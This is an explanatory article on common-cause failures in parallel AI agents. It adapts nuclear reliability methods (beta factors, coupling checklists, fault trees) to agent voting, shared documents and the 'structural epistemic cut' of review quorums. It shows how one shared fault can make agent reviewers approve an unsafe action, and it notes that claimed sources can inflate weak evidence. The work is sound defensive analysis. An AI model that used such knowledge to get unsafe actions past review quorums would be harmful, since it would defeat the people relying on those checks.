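# Common-cause failures in parallel AI agents: shared tests, documents, tools and environments

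## What common-cause failure means when several agents attempt one task

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more redundant parts fail because of one shared cause. Nuclear engineers worked out how to analyse such failures because a reactor with several backup pumps can still lose all of them at once. AI agents that attempt one task in parallel have the same weakness. Developers add extra agents so that one agent's mistake will not decide the outcome, but they give little protection when the mistake comes from something all the agents use, such as an outdated web page or a faulty test.

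### Agents, attempts and merge rules

A large language model produces text. A language-model agent is such a model joined to software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) counts tools, communication protocols and memory among the parts of that software. The agent works in a loop. The model picks a tool, such as a web search or a database query, the software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. The software, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, also assembles the text given to the model at each step. An agent's answer therefore depends on much more than the model, since a long run can take in dozens of retrieved pages and tool results, any of which may be wrong.

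An attempt is one agent's complete try at a task. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two attempts by one model can differ, and one may succeed where the other failed. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) call running several complete attempts replica parallelism and dividing a task among agents structural parallelism. In their account, replicas use extra computation to improve accuracy, while dividing the work mainly saves time. The researchers tested both approaches on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. Their baseline agent system answered 43% of the easiest questions correctly. Three replicas with a model judging between them reached 57% in the best configuration. When the system simply returned the first replica to finish normally, accuracy fell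 to between 36% and 39%. The benefit of replicas therefore depends heavily on the merge rule, which turns several attempts into one output.

The simplest way to merge attempts is a majority vote, which suits short answers that a program can compare. Voting can fail even without a shared fault. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used a vote among candidates to choose each next action for agents that operate websites. On one benchmark, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty, probably because the votes split between differently worded versions of the same action. For long research tasks, some developers instead have another agent read all the attempts and compose one answer, as in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026).

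Unanimity is a stricter rule, useful when agents must approve a risky action such as deleting a database. One refusal blocks the action, which makes a wrong approval less likely but also lets a single mistaken agent hold up a good proposal.

Other systems choose an attempt with a verifier, which is anything that decides whether an attempt is acceptable, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a scoring program or a judging model. Best-of-N selection runs N agents and keeps the attempt with the highest score. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run drawn at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two runs averages 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. The gain flattens as more agents are added. On the paper's twelve tasks, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of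 the improvement that 100 agents did.

When only one attempt at a task is right, a majority vote would fail, but selection can still succeed if the verifier recognises the right attempt. In the GAIA tests by Xu and colleagues, the configuration that scored 57% had at least one correct replica on 70% of the questions. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found the same gap between producing a correct attempt and selecting it across search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and named it the verification gap.

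### The definition from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by working out which combinations of component failures would lead to it. Plants carry spare pumps, valves and generators, and if these failed independently of one another, the loss of a whole set would be very rare. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most of the recent assessments had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage. In six Swedish studies, motor-operated valves and pumps ranked highest among these contributors.

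The IAEA defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. NUREG/CR-5485, a guideline that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1998, defines them more exactly as events in which two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. The guideline divides that shared cause into the root cause, which is the underlying fault, and the coupling factor, which is what exposes several components to it.

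Its example is a pair of relief valves, which should open when the pressure in a system passes a set value. Technicians calibrate both valves using the same written procedure, which contains an error. Neither valve has a mechanical defect, but neither will open at the right pressure. The root cause is the error in the procedure, and the coupling factor is the use of that procedure on both valves. Such trouble has been common enough in real plants that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency devoted one volume of its *ICDE Project Report* to safety and relief valves alone.

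The root cause and the coupling have separate remedies. Correcting the procedure removes this root cause. Having another crew calibrate one of the valves by an independently written procedure weakens the coupling, so the next error, whatever it is, will probably affect only one valve.

A later NRC report keeps the guideline's term "common-cause component group" for a set of components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have similar missions, manufacturers, maintenance or environments. For agents, a common-cause group can be any set of agents or checks that one shared fault could defeat together. Similarity is less useful for identifying these groups than it is for valves, as a chemical-safety system shows.

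### Three agents and one stale page

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency site, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the statements from the images. The researchers replaced the reading agent with three agents, each built on a different model, and took a majority vote on every statement. On substances with two or more statements, the strongest model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69, and the weakest failed in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. It corrected nearly all the weaker models' misreadings but did no better than the strongest model alone. The runs covered only seven such substances.

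Suppose the agency adds a hazard statement to a page after the system has saved its copy. All three agents read the old copy correctly, so they all omit the new statement and vote unanimously for an incomplete list. The root cause is the stale copy, and the coupling factor is that every agent reads it. The experiment's error counts could not have revealed this fault, because the researchers used saved snapshots as fixed input and checked the answers against the same official record. Tunctürk and colleagues make the general point that copies of the final agent cannot mask an error that every copy receives from an earlier stage.

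Unlike a valve, an agent might notice that something is wrong, such as an old date on the page, and look elsewhere. Exposure to a fault therefore does not guarantee failure. However, when Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, they found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

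The coupling can also arise without being designed in. Three agents that seem independent because they run their own searches may still reach the same source by different search paths, as *TRACE* (2026) points out in proposing a way to select among search attempts.

### Other ways for agents to fail together

Agents can be wrong at the same time by coincidence. If three agents each err on one task in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three will err together on about one task in a thousand. A new set of attempts usually won't repeat a coincidental failure, but new attempts at the hazard lookup would use the same stale copy. When many wrong answers are possible, agreement on the same one also makes a common cause more plausible. Such agreement is much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

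In a cascade, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues list cascading reliability failures among the main hazards of multi-agent systems, and Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a typical course: a retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, memory preserves it, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes an outside system. Parallel agents that never see one another's work cannot pass errors along this way, but a bad page that each of them opens separately can still mislead them all.

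The same event can be both a cascading failure and a common-cause failure, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. If the agent that makes the images cuts off the bottom of a page, the error cascades through the system as a whole, but it is a common cause for the three readers. Letting agents share work also has benefits. Wang, Chen and colleagues grouped 100 agents into teams of ten with a common forum, and the best of the ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. Because an error can spread within a team, an analyst should count the teams as ten independent attempts, not 100.

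Parts can also fail together because they all need the same other part to work. Pumps stop when the electricity fails, even if nothing is wrong with the pumps. The IAEA advises analysts to include known dependencies of this sort explicitly in the plant model, and to reserve the common-cause terms for dependencies whose mechanisms the model does not spell out. Analysts usually quantify those remaining dependencies with a single number such as the beta factor, the fraction of one part's failure probability that is due to causes shared with its redundant counterparts. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta factor as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508.

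The search service and the program that counts the votes are both needed parts in this sense. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a vote counter failing on 5% of requests would wipe out most of voting's advantage over the middle model. With agents, a component can fail in two ways. A search service that stops and returns an error message halts every agent, and the operator knows about it. If the service keeps returning last month's pages instead, the agents carry on and finish with confident wrong answers. This is a silent fault, a plausible wrong result with no error message.

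### Shared inputs and shared models

Much of the discussion of redundancy among agents concerns whether to run three copies of one model or mix several models. What the agents read is a separate choice. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a proposal to delete a copy of a database that is still serving three queries. A monitoring service wrongly reports that it is serving none. Three reviewers who all rely on that service have the same false grounds for approval, even if they run on models from three different companies. If three copies of one model each checked a different source (the monitoring service, the network traffic or the database's own status report), two of them would have evidence that the database is in use.

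He and Yu simulated all four combinations, with these rates of unsafe approval when one source was faulty:

| Reviewers | Majority, 2 of 3 | Unanimity, 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity helps a little even when reviewers share evidence, because each simulated reviewer resists the false reading roughly one time in ten and one refusal blocks approval. The figures are weak evidence about real models, since the reviewers were random draws with preset error rates. The comparison also left out faults in the models themselves, so mixing models had almost no chance to show a benefit. The simulation does show the structure of the problem clearly. He and Yu describe it with the "structural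 epistemic cut", the smallest number of modelled faults that can reach enough voters to approve an action, which is one when the reviewers share evidence, whichever models they use.

The IAEA guide describes a similar case at the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, where two motor-driven pumps and one turbine-driven pump supplied backup feedwater. The different drives protected against the loss of either power source, but steam collecting in the pumps could disable all three, and the analysts gave that mechanism its own term in their model. The IAEA normally treats fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, but it warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Three different AI models that share one document fit that warning well.

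Good documents do not remove faults in the models themselves. Reid and colleagues use the term monoculture collapse for agents on similar models that fail on the same inputs. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured something similar in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must work out what their teammates know. Copies of one model were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Some of the excess came from situations that were hard for every model. But copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the situations and the model's own accuracy would predict. Two smaller models did not show this additional effect. Mixing models removes the excess specific to one model, but not the excess caused by situations that are hard for all of them.

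*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 missed the same 17, about 5%. That is a small number of problems, and a wrong reference answer in the benchmark would produce the same pattern as a problem that is hard for every model. Still, if the models' errors were independent, all 67 would almost never miss the same problem. Programmers found a similar problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions still fail on the same difficult inputs.

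Inputs and models are not always clearly separate. Agents on different models often receive the same prompt, which is an input and can carry a mistake to all of them. Different models may also learn the same information in training. The chemical classifications in the study by Tunctürk and colleagues are public, so the models may have learned them this way. The researchers told the agents to ignore general chemical knowledge but could not enforce this. An outdated classification could then reach three different models through their training, even if each had an up-to-date page to read.

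## Listing what the agents share

Operators need to list what the agents share before they can guard against shared faults. Some items are obvious, such as the task prompt, but others are easy to miss because the sharing happens several steps upstream. For example, two search services may draw on the same index.

### A checklist for finding coupling factors

In the screening procedure in NUREG/CR-5485, analysts first list the coupling factors in a set of redundant components, meaning what the components have in common: design, procedures, location, environment, and connections to other equipment. They then ask whether a defence breaks the coupling, such as having different crews maintain different pumps. This order is useful because defences lapse, and nobody will think to reconsider a factor that was left off the list because its defence looked good enough.

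The checklist carries over to agents fairly well:

| Coupling factor | Example in a plant | Equivalents for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | Pumps with identical seals | Model, agent software, system prompt |
| Same procedure | One calibration procedure for two valves | Task prompt, working instructions, test suite |
| Same location | Two pumps in a room that can flood | Container image, server, cloud region |
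| Same environment | Heat or dust that reaches several motors | Repository snapshot, installed packages, system clock |
| Same interface | One power supply or control signal | Search service, cache, package index, credentials |

A container image is a bundle of files and programs used to set up the isolated workspace where an agent runs. A repository snapshot is a copy of the program code at one moment. A package index supplies software libraries, a cache stores earlier results for reuse, and credentials determine what an agent is allowed to read. Some of these items fit under more than one heading, but it doesn't matter which one is used as long as every item is listed.

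The checklist identifies candidates for a common-cause group, but analysts still have to decide which ones belong. The US standard for plant risk assessment requires them to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reports that analysts have no guidance on how to weigh these factors, such as a rule for when a different manufacturer is reason enough to take a component out of a group. It also notes that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. The same problem arises with agents when two vendors sell access to the same model or search index.

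Looking for likely faults does not replace looking for couplings. Idaho National Laboratory sorted 434 common-cause failures from US plants by 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. It found that one cause could usually spread through several coupling factors, and that one factor could carry several causes. Outdated information can reach agents through the repository snapshot, the cache or the model's training, so closing one route leaves the others open.

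### An inventory for five coding agents

Suppose a company wants to delete an old function from a software library. Five coding agents each investigate whether anything still uses the function, then vote to delete or keep it. The system deletes it if three vote to delete. The company's billing service still calls the function. The inventory below lists items the agents share that could cause them to miss this call.

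| Shared item | Possible fault | Agents reached | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | Leaves billing off the list of services to search | 1–5 | Compare the list with the company's register of services |
| Repository snapshot | Predates the billing code that calls the function | 1–5 | Compare its version identifier with the current one |
| Container image | Its text-search program skips some file types | 1, 2 | Search for a line known to be in such a file |
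| Package index | Supplies an old billing package that does not call the function | 1–5 | Compare installed versions with those on the live servers |
| Code-search service | Has not indexed the billing code | 1, 2, 4 | Search for a known line of billing code |
| Search cache | Returns results from before the billing code existed | 1, 2 | Repeat the search with the cache off |
| Usage monitor | Reports no calls because it has lost contact with the billing servers | 1, 2, 3 | Call the function from a billing server and see whether the count rises |
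| Test suite | Has no test of billing, so it passes after the deletion | 1–5 | Delete a function that billing needs and see whether a test fails |
| Credentials | Cannot read the billing repository, so searches there come back empty | 4, 5 | Use them to open a known billing file |
| Model | Overlooks calls in which the program assembles the function's name as it runs | 1, 2, 3 | Give it a small program containing such a call |

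Every row is a common-cause group because one fault could mislead at least two agents. The faults are also silent, so most of the checks look for something the operator already knows is there.

The easiest way to list what the agents share is to work backwards from the final decision, asking what each voter reads and where that material comes from. Whoever wrote the tests belongs on the list too. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for agents, gives the example of one model that writes a skill, infers its specification, generates examples and then judges them. If the model misunderstands the goal, several favourable judgements may all rest on that one misunderstanding.

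Agent 1 belongs to nine of the ten groups. The NRC advises reactor analysts to avoid such overlap by keeping redundant components at a single reactor in one group, because overlapping groups can count the same failure twice. That advice suits models that combine all causes into one set of numbers. INL prefers a newer method that estimates each cause separately and lets a component belong to several groups. The inventory already separates causes by row, so overlap is harmless as long as no fault appears twice. For example, if the cache stores results from the code-search service, gaps in the service's index will also affect every agent that reads the cache. The analyst should add those agents to the service's row instead of listing the gaps again under the cache.

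Cloud engineers have automated part of this work. *Heading off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses "risk group" to mean a set of components whose simultaneous failure could cause an outage. In one Amazon outage, a glitch on a single storage server disabled the storage service across the US-East region, and the virtual machines that relied on it also failed. The Independence-as-a-Service system collects information about such dependencies before anything fails. This is easier for cloud services than for agents, because cloud dependencies are mostly set by configuration, whereas agents often choose what to read during the run.

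### Fault domains and the structural epistemic cut

He and Yu apply similar reasoning to votes. For each possible fault, they list the voters it could reach and call this set an epistemic fault domain ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). These domains may overlap. In the table, the domain of the usage monitor's fault is agents 1, 2 and 3.

The structural epistemic cut is the smallest number of faults that can reach enough voters to approve an action. Let h(s) be the largest number of voters that any s faults can reach together. If approval takes m votes, the cut is the smallest s for which h(s) is at least m. The model also includes a private fault for each voter, such as an ordinary misreading, that reaches nobody else. The cut is never larger than m, because m private faults are always enough.

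In one of their examples, five voters decide on an action and three approvals are enough. Three of the voters rely on the same stale feed of telemetry (automatic measurements). One fault therefore reaches three voters, so h(1) is 3 and the cut is 1. If only two voters relied on the feed and the others shared nothing, h(1) would be 2. The cut would also be 2, because it would take a second fault to reach a third voter. Five voters with nothing in common would have a cut of 3.

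The vote on deleting the function also has a cut of 1, since seven of the ten faults in the inventory each reach at least three agents. If the company eliminated those seven, only the faults in the container image, the cache and the credentials would remain, and none of them reaches more than two agents. The image and credential faults together reach four, so the cut would be 2. The image and cache faults together reach only agents 1 and 2, which is not enough, so the result depends on which agents the faults reach as well as how many faults there are.

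For larger votes, the cut can be estimated quickly. If a vote needs m approvals and no fault reaches more than r voters, the cut is at least m divided by r, rounded up, and at most m. For example, if a vote needs four approvals and no fault reaches more than two voters, the cut is between 2 and 4. With five agents and ten faults, a person can find the exact value by trying the combinations, but computing it can become very slow as the group grows. He and Yu showed that the problem is at least as hard as set cover, a well-known hard problem in computer science.

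The cut also depends on how far upstream the inventory goes. Suppose two voters must both approve, and each uses a different API (a service that other programs can query), but both APIs read from one database. If the inventory stops at the APIs, each API fault reaches only one voter, so it takes two faults to reach both and the cut is 2. If the inventory includes the database, a single error there reaches both voters, so the cut is 1 for the same system.

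For this reason, He and Yu define every cut relative to an explicit list of possible faults, the epistemic fault basis. An analyst can list faults at the level of services, source data, data centres or providers, and each level supports a different claim about the system. The analyst has to define what each fault does, include common ancestors up to the list's stated boundary, and enter each cause only once. Adding faults to the list can lower the cut but cannot raise it, because any set of faults that was enough before is still enough. The same is true of adding a newly discovered voter to an existing fault's domain.

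### When extra voters help

A vote of any size can have a cut of 1. If a thousand voters all read one database, an error in it reaches all of them, which is enough voters to approve the action whatever the threshold. The cut can't be smaller than 1, because approval requires at least one voter. The proof shows only that a large vote can be this weak, and whether a particular vote is depends on what its voters read.

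Adding voters without changing the number of approvals required can never raise the cut. Any set of faults that could produce enough approvals in the original group can still do so in the larger one, and the new voters may make a smaller set sufficient. For example, if five voters share nothing and three approvals are needed, the cut is 3. If two voters who use the same telemetry as the first are added and the threshold stays at three, the cut falls to 1, because a single telemetry fault can affect three voters.

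Ordinary majority votes are different because the threshold rises with the number of voters. In the example where stale telemetry reaches three of five voters, adding two voters with their own sources would change the vote from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7. The telemetry would still reach only three voters, so the cut would rise from 1 to 2. If the new voters used the same telemetry, it would reach five of the seven and the cut would stay at 1.

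An operator who finds the cut too low can replace some of the voters that share a source, give them separate sources, or raise the threshold, and then has to hold the vote again. Raising the threshold makes good actions easier to block, a risk the structural epistemic cut doesn't measure because it covers only wrong approvals. Stopping an action takes three refusals in a 3-of-5 vote but only two in a 4-of-5 vote, so a faulty source that wrongly reports a function as still in use could block its deletion by misleading two voters instead of three.

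When a test suite alone decides which patch to accept, a single fault in the suite can cause a wrong patch to be accepted. The suite's cut is therefore 1, however many agents wrote patches.

### From the cut to the number of faults needed

The cut counts the faults needed to reach enough voters. An operator would rather know how many faults it would take to cause an unsafe approval. He and Yu proved that this number cannot be smaller than the cut if three assumptions hold:

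- Approving an unsafe action always counts as a wrong judgement.
- At least one active fault from the list lies behind every wrong approval.
- The domain recorded for each fault includes every voter that the fault really reaches, though it may include others as well.

To prove this, suppose the system approves an unsafe action. Then enough voters to approve it must have judged wrongly. Each wrong approval comes from a listed fault whose domain contains the voter who gave it, so together the active faults reach enough voters to approve the action. The cut is by definition the smallest number of faults that can do that, so at least that many must have been active.

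Each assumption can fail in practice. The company's rules might permit a harmful deletion, so agents could apply the rules correctly and still approve it. Several agents might share a weakness that nobody listed. A log might miss a database query, leaving a voter out of a domain. Even when the assumptions hold, a cut of 2 means only that no single listed fault can cause an unsafe approval, not that such an approval is unlikely. A system with a cut of 2 whose faults both occur every week can be in more danger than one with a cut of 1 whose fault occurs once in ten years.

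### What the inventory cannot show

The inventory shows which agents are exposed, but exposed agents do not always fail. An engineering model that INL reviewed separates three probabilities that people often combine when they call something "shared". The first is the probability that a harmful condition is present. Coupling strength is the probability that the condition, once present at one component, spreads to others. Fragility is the probability that a component fails when the condition is present. For the usage monitor, these correspond to how often its count is wrong, how likely other agents are to consult it once one has, and how often an agent believes the count without checking further.

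INL decided against using this model for reactors, partly because plant records rarely contain the data needed to estimate fragility. Fragility is easier to estimate for agents, because a developer can give an agent the same false count hundreds of times and see how often it votes to delete the function.

Ignoring fragility makes the cut cautious, because it assumes the fault could mislead every exposed voter. Leaving an ancestor out of the inventory makes the cut too high, so He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. Applied strictly, that rule would give many systems a cut of 1, since few operators know everything a commercial search service depends on. As a compromise, operators can state where the inventory stops and report the cut only for faults within that boundary.

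An inventory may not capture every source of dependence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten language models that judged which of two responses was better. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten provided only as much evidence as 3.51 judges with unrelated errors. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the overlap, so a list of models and prompts would have missed at least part of what the judges had in common. Some of the overlap may occur because certain pairs of responses are hard for any judge.

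Nuclear analysts leave some known couplings out of their risk models. In 1998, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one US reactor. The NRC still recommends against giving shared parts of otherwise different pumps their own term in the risk model, because there is too little data to estimate that term well. It recommends that analysts treat the omission as a known uncertainty instead. An agent inventory can likewise include a suspected link, marked as unconfirmed and unmeasured.

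### Recording where the evidence came from

A reactor pump normally has the same power supply every day, but an agent may use different sources on every run. An inventory written before the run can list the tools available to the agents, but a log is needed to show which ones they used and what those tools returned. He and Yu therefore work out the fault domains twice, from the plan before the run and from the log afterwards. Their proposed controller uses the log-based version to decide whether an approved action may go ahead.

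The agents' answers cannot replace the log. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that reports alone do not generally reveal whether they share an original source, or "evidence root". Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both call it true. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the statement is true is still 70%. If the reports are independent, it is about 84.5%. The reports look identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the right probability every time.

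Comparing how similar the reports are does not reliably show how many real sources are behind them. Bara tested a method that groups similar reports and counts each group as one. Changing how alike the reports looked shifted the average number of groups by about 1.4. A fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.04, which could easily be chance.

To rebuild the fault domains after a run, an operator needs a record of:

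- the model version, agent software and exact prompt;
- the repository version, container image and installed packages;
- each tool call, with its time, query, result and the name of the credential, but not the secret itself;
- the source behind each result, including its version or date and whether a cache supplied it;
- the documents and results that went into each summary that another agent later read.

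Verifiers need a similar record. *SCAFFOLD* recommends disclosing who or what made the judgement, which data it used, where the reference answers came from and which kinds of failure it could detect.

Some software for this already exists. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from, to cover agents. It records each tool call as an activity and links it to the agent responsible, the inputs and outputs, and any model calls that informed it. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes two ways to collect such records. Monitoring software can track data passing through databases, message queues and file systems without changing the agents' code. Developers can also add recording code to individual functions, which takes more work but captures finer detail about each task.

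The records have to go back to the original sources. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), a follow-up paper by He and Yu, gives the example of one conclusion based on readings A and B and another based on readings A and C. If the log lists only the intermediate steps, the conclusions seem to have separate support, but an error in reading A would undermine both. He and Yu therefore count two conclusions as separate only if they share no original reading, collecting service or source of failure. By this rule, five agents that all rely on one source count once, while a single agent can count three times if it reaches the same conclusion separately from three independent sources.

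An agent's own statement about its sources is not reliable enough. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to a message, even when nothing confirmed the claim. Anyone who can edit the text can therefore make weak evidence look strong. In the follow-up by He and Yu, trusted software collects and signs each reading, and a signed map groups collectors that could fail together. The signature shows where a reading came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the reading is true. For example, a usage monitor that has lost contact with the billing servers would still produce a validly signed count of zero.

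Even a complete log does not prove that the sources it lists are independent. As Bara points out, two documents with no recorded common ancestor may still share a source that nobody recorded, and a supplier that wants to appear independent may conceal one. Model training is another unrecorded source. An agent told only to paraphrase a report may correct or add to it from what the model learned in training, and no record of tool calls will show that.

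## Calculating how much a shared fault costs

An inventory shows which agents a fault can reach, and the structural epistemic cut gives the smallest number of faults that could make a vote return a wrong answer. To decide whether a shared fault is worth fixing, an operator also needs to know how many wrong results it causes. That number depends on how often the agents fail, how many of their failures are shared, and how the merge rule combines their answers.

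### The beta-factor model

In *Common Cause Failures*, the reliability engineer Rausand describes the beta-factor model as the one analysts use most. The model splits an agent's failure probability, Q, into two parts. Beta (β) is the fraction of Q due to causes that make every agent fail at once, so the shared part is βQ. The rest is private, meaning it comes from causes that affect each agent independently.

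Suppose three agents each fail on 10% of tasks and beta is 0.3. A shared cause then defeats all three on 3% of tasks. On the other 97%, each agent must fail often enough for its own reasons to bring its total up to 10%. This private failure rate, q, is

q = (Q − βQ) / (1 − βQ) = 0.07 / 0.97 ≈ 7.2%

A majority vote fails when at least two of the three agents fail. If failures are independent, the probability is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, because there are three ways for exactly two agents to fail and one way for all three to fail. With q at 7.2%, this comes to about 1.5%. Adding the shared part gives

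3% + 97% × 1.5% ≈ 4.4%

If all the failures were independent, the vote would fail on only 2.8% of tasks. The shared cause makes a much larger difference to the chance that all three agents fail, which is about 3.0% with it and 0.1% without it. This chance matters when a wrong action needs unanimous approval, or when a reliable verifier can pick out a single correct attempt.

Adding agents helps much less when some causes are shared:

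| Agents | Majority fails, all failures independent | Majority fails, beta 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |

Going from three agents to nine cuts the failure rate about thirtyfold if failures are independent, but only by about a third if beta is 0.3. Adding agents cannot bring the failure rate below βQ, which is 3% in this example. With five agents, shared faults already cause about nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so the operator would gain more by reducing shared faults than by adding two more agents.

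Shared causes become more important as agents become more reliable. Halving Q halves the shared part, but it cuts the chance of two private failures coinciding to about a quarter. If three agents each failed on one task in a thousand and beta were only 0.1, shared causes would spoil about 100 votes in a million, and coinciding private failures would spoil about two. *Use of the PDS Method for Railway Applications*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, found that common causes likewise completely dominate independent failures in railway signalling equipment.

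The calculation counts any two failures as a failed vote. But agents that fail for unrelated reasons often give different wrong answers, so none wins a majority. Shared causes therefore account for an even larger fraction of the wrong answers that win a vote.

Rausand points out that the model can mislead an analyst who uses it to judge a repair. Suppose the operator removes half of the shared causes. The private failure rate stays the same, Q falls from 10% to about 8.6%, and the vote fails on 3.0% of tasks. An analyst who halves beta to 0.15 but leaves Q at 10% in effect counts the removed failures as private, and calculates that the vote fails on 3.6% of tasks. A variant, the C-factor model, avoids this error by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the private ones, so that removing shared causes lowers the total.

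### A known fault in a shared document

Beta combines all the shared causes in one number. If the operator knows about a particular shared input, a separate calculation for that input is more informative.

Suppose three agents all rely on one document, which is wrong in 5% of tasks. An agent fails 90% of the time when the document is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Once the state of the document is given, the agents fail independently:

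| | Document right | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 95% | 5% |
| One agent fails | 5% | 90% |
| Majority of three fails | 0.7% | 97.2% |

Weighting each column by its share of tasks gives an overall failure rate of 9.25% for one agent and about 5.5% for the vote. If each agent still failed on 9.25% of tasks but the failures were independent, the vote would fail on 2.4%. This would be the case if each agent read a separate document and the errors in those documents were unrelated. Sharing the document therefore adds about three wrong results per hundred tasks.

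Voting lowers accuracy on the tasks where the document is wrong. A single agent gets 10% of those tasks right, while a majority vote of three gets 2.8% right and a majority vote of five gets less than 1%. Voting is still worthwhile overall because it corrects most of the mistakes agents make when the document is right. But as the number of agents grows, the overall failure rate levels off at about 5%, which is how often the document is wrong.

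The separate calculation also lets the operator compare repairs:

| Change | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Agents fail half as often when the document is right | 5.0% |
| Agents fail 50% of the time when it is wrong, instead of 90% | 3.2% |
| Each agent reads a separate document with unrelated errors | 2.4% |
| The document is wrong in 1% of tasks, instead of 5% | 1.7% |

With these numbers, checking the document more carefully helps most, and using a model that makes fewer ordinary mistakes barely helps. If the document were already right 99.5% of the time, ordinary mistakes would matter more.

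### Which causes to model separately

Engineers use both kinds of calculation in one analysis. They usually start from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Following the IAEA's rule, they enter each known shared cause in the tree as its own event and use beta for the remaining shared causes.

Rausand illustrates this with two sensors that should detect high pressure. The tree has one event for each sensor failing by itself, one for solids plugging the tap through which both sensors measure the pressure, and one for someone miscalibrating both sensors. Rausand recommends separate events for human errors, shared equipment, environmental events such as lightning, and failures of services such as power and cooling.

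A fault in a shared component can be hard to recognize. SINTEF's *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* describes a facility where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. This looked like a typical common-cause failure of the valves until investigators found that they all drew their power from one hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after a recent overhaul. SINTEF concluded that the reliability calculation should ideally treat the hydraulic unit as a separate source of failure. The same applies to a search service that returns stale pages to five agents. If an analyst records five agent failures and raises beta, the calculation will not show that the search service needs repair.

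In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) from Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC and the University of California, Los Angeles make a similar distinction for the digital systems that control reactors. In an "internal" common-cause failure, redundant parts of a digital system fail together, for example when they run redundant software that performs the same function. In an "external" one, a single failure of the digital system affects several pieces of equipment, which may belong to different plant systems and do different jobs.

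Ma and colleagues note that people who worry about common-cause failure in digital technology sometimes mean the external kind. The external kind does not fit the traditional definition, because the equipment depends on the control system by design. They therefore want analysts to model these dependencies explicitly instead of using the parametric methods developed for hardware. For agents, a blind spot shared by three copies of one model resembles an internal failure, and a faulty search service that supplies all three resembles an external one.

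In the shared document example, suppose a fifth of the agents' failures on correct documents also have unidentified shared causes. Applying a beta of 0.2 to those failures raises the vote's failure rate on correct documents from 0.7% to 1.5%, and its overall rate from 5.5% to 6.3%. The analyst has to estimate this beta from failures that did not involve a wrong document. A beta estimated from all failures would already include the document errors, so adding the document as a separate event would count them twice.

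### When only some of the agents fail together

In the beta-factor model, a cause makes either one agent or all of them fail. Real faults often affect several agents but not all. In the inventory for the five coding agents, for example, the faulty container image affected two agents and the faulty usage monitor affected three.

Alpha factors allow for this. Each one is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of agents fail from the same cause. If three agents have 100 failure events, of which 80 affect one agent, 12 affect two and 8 affect all three, the alpha factors are 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08.

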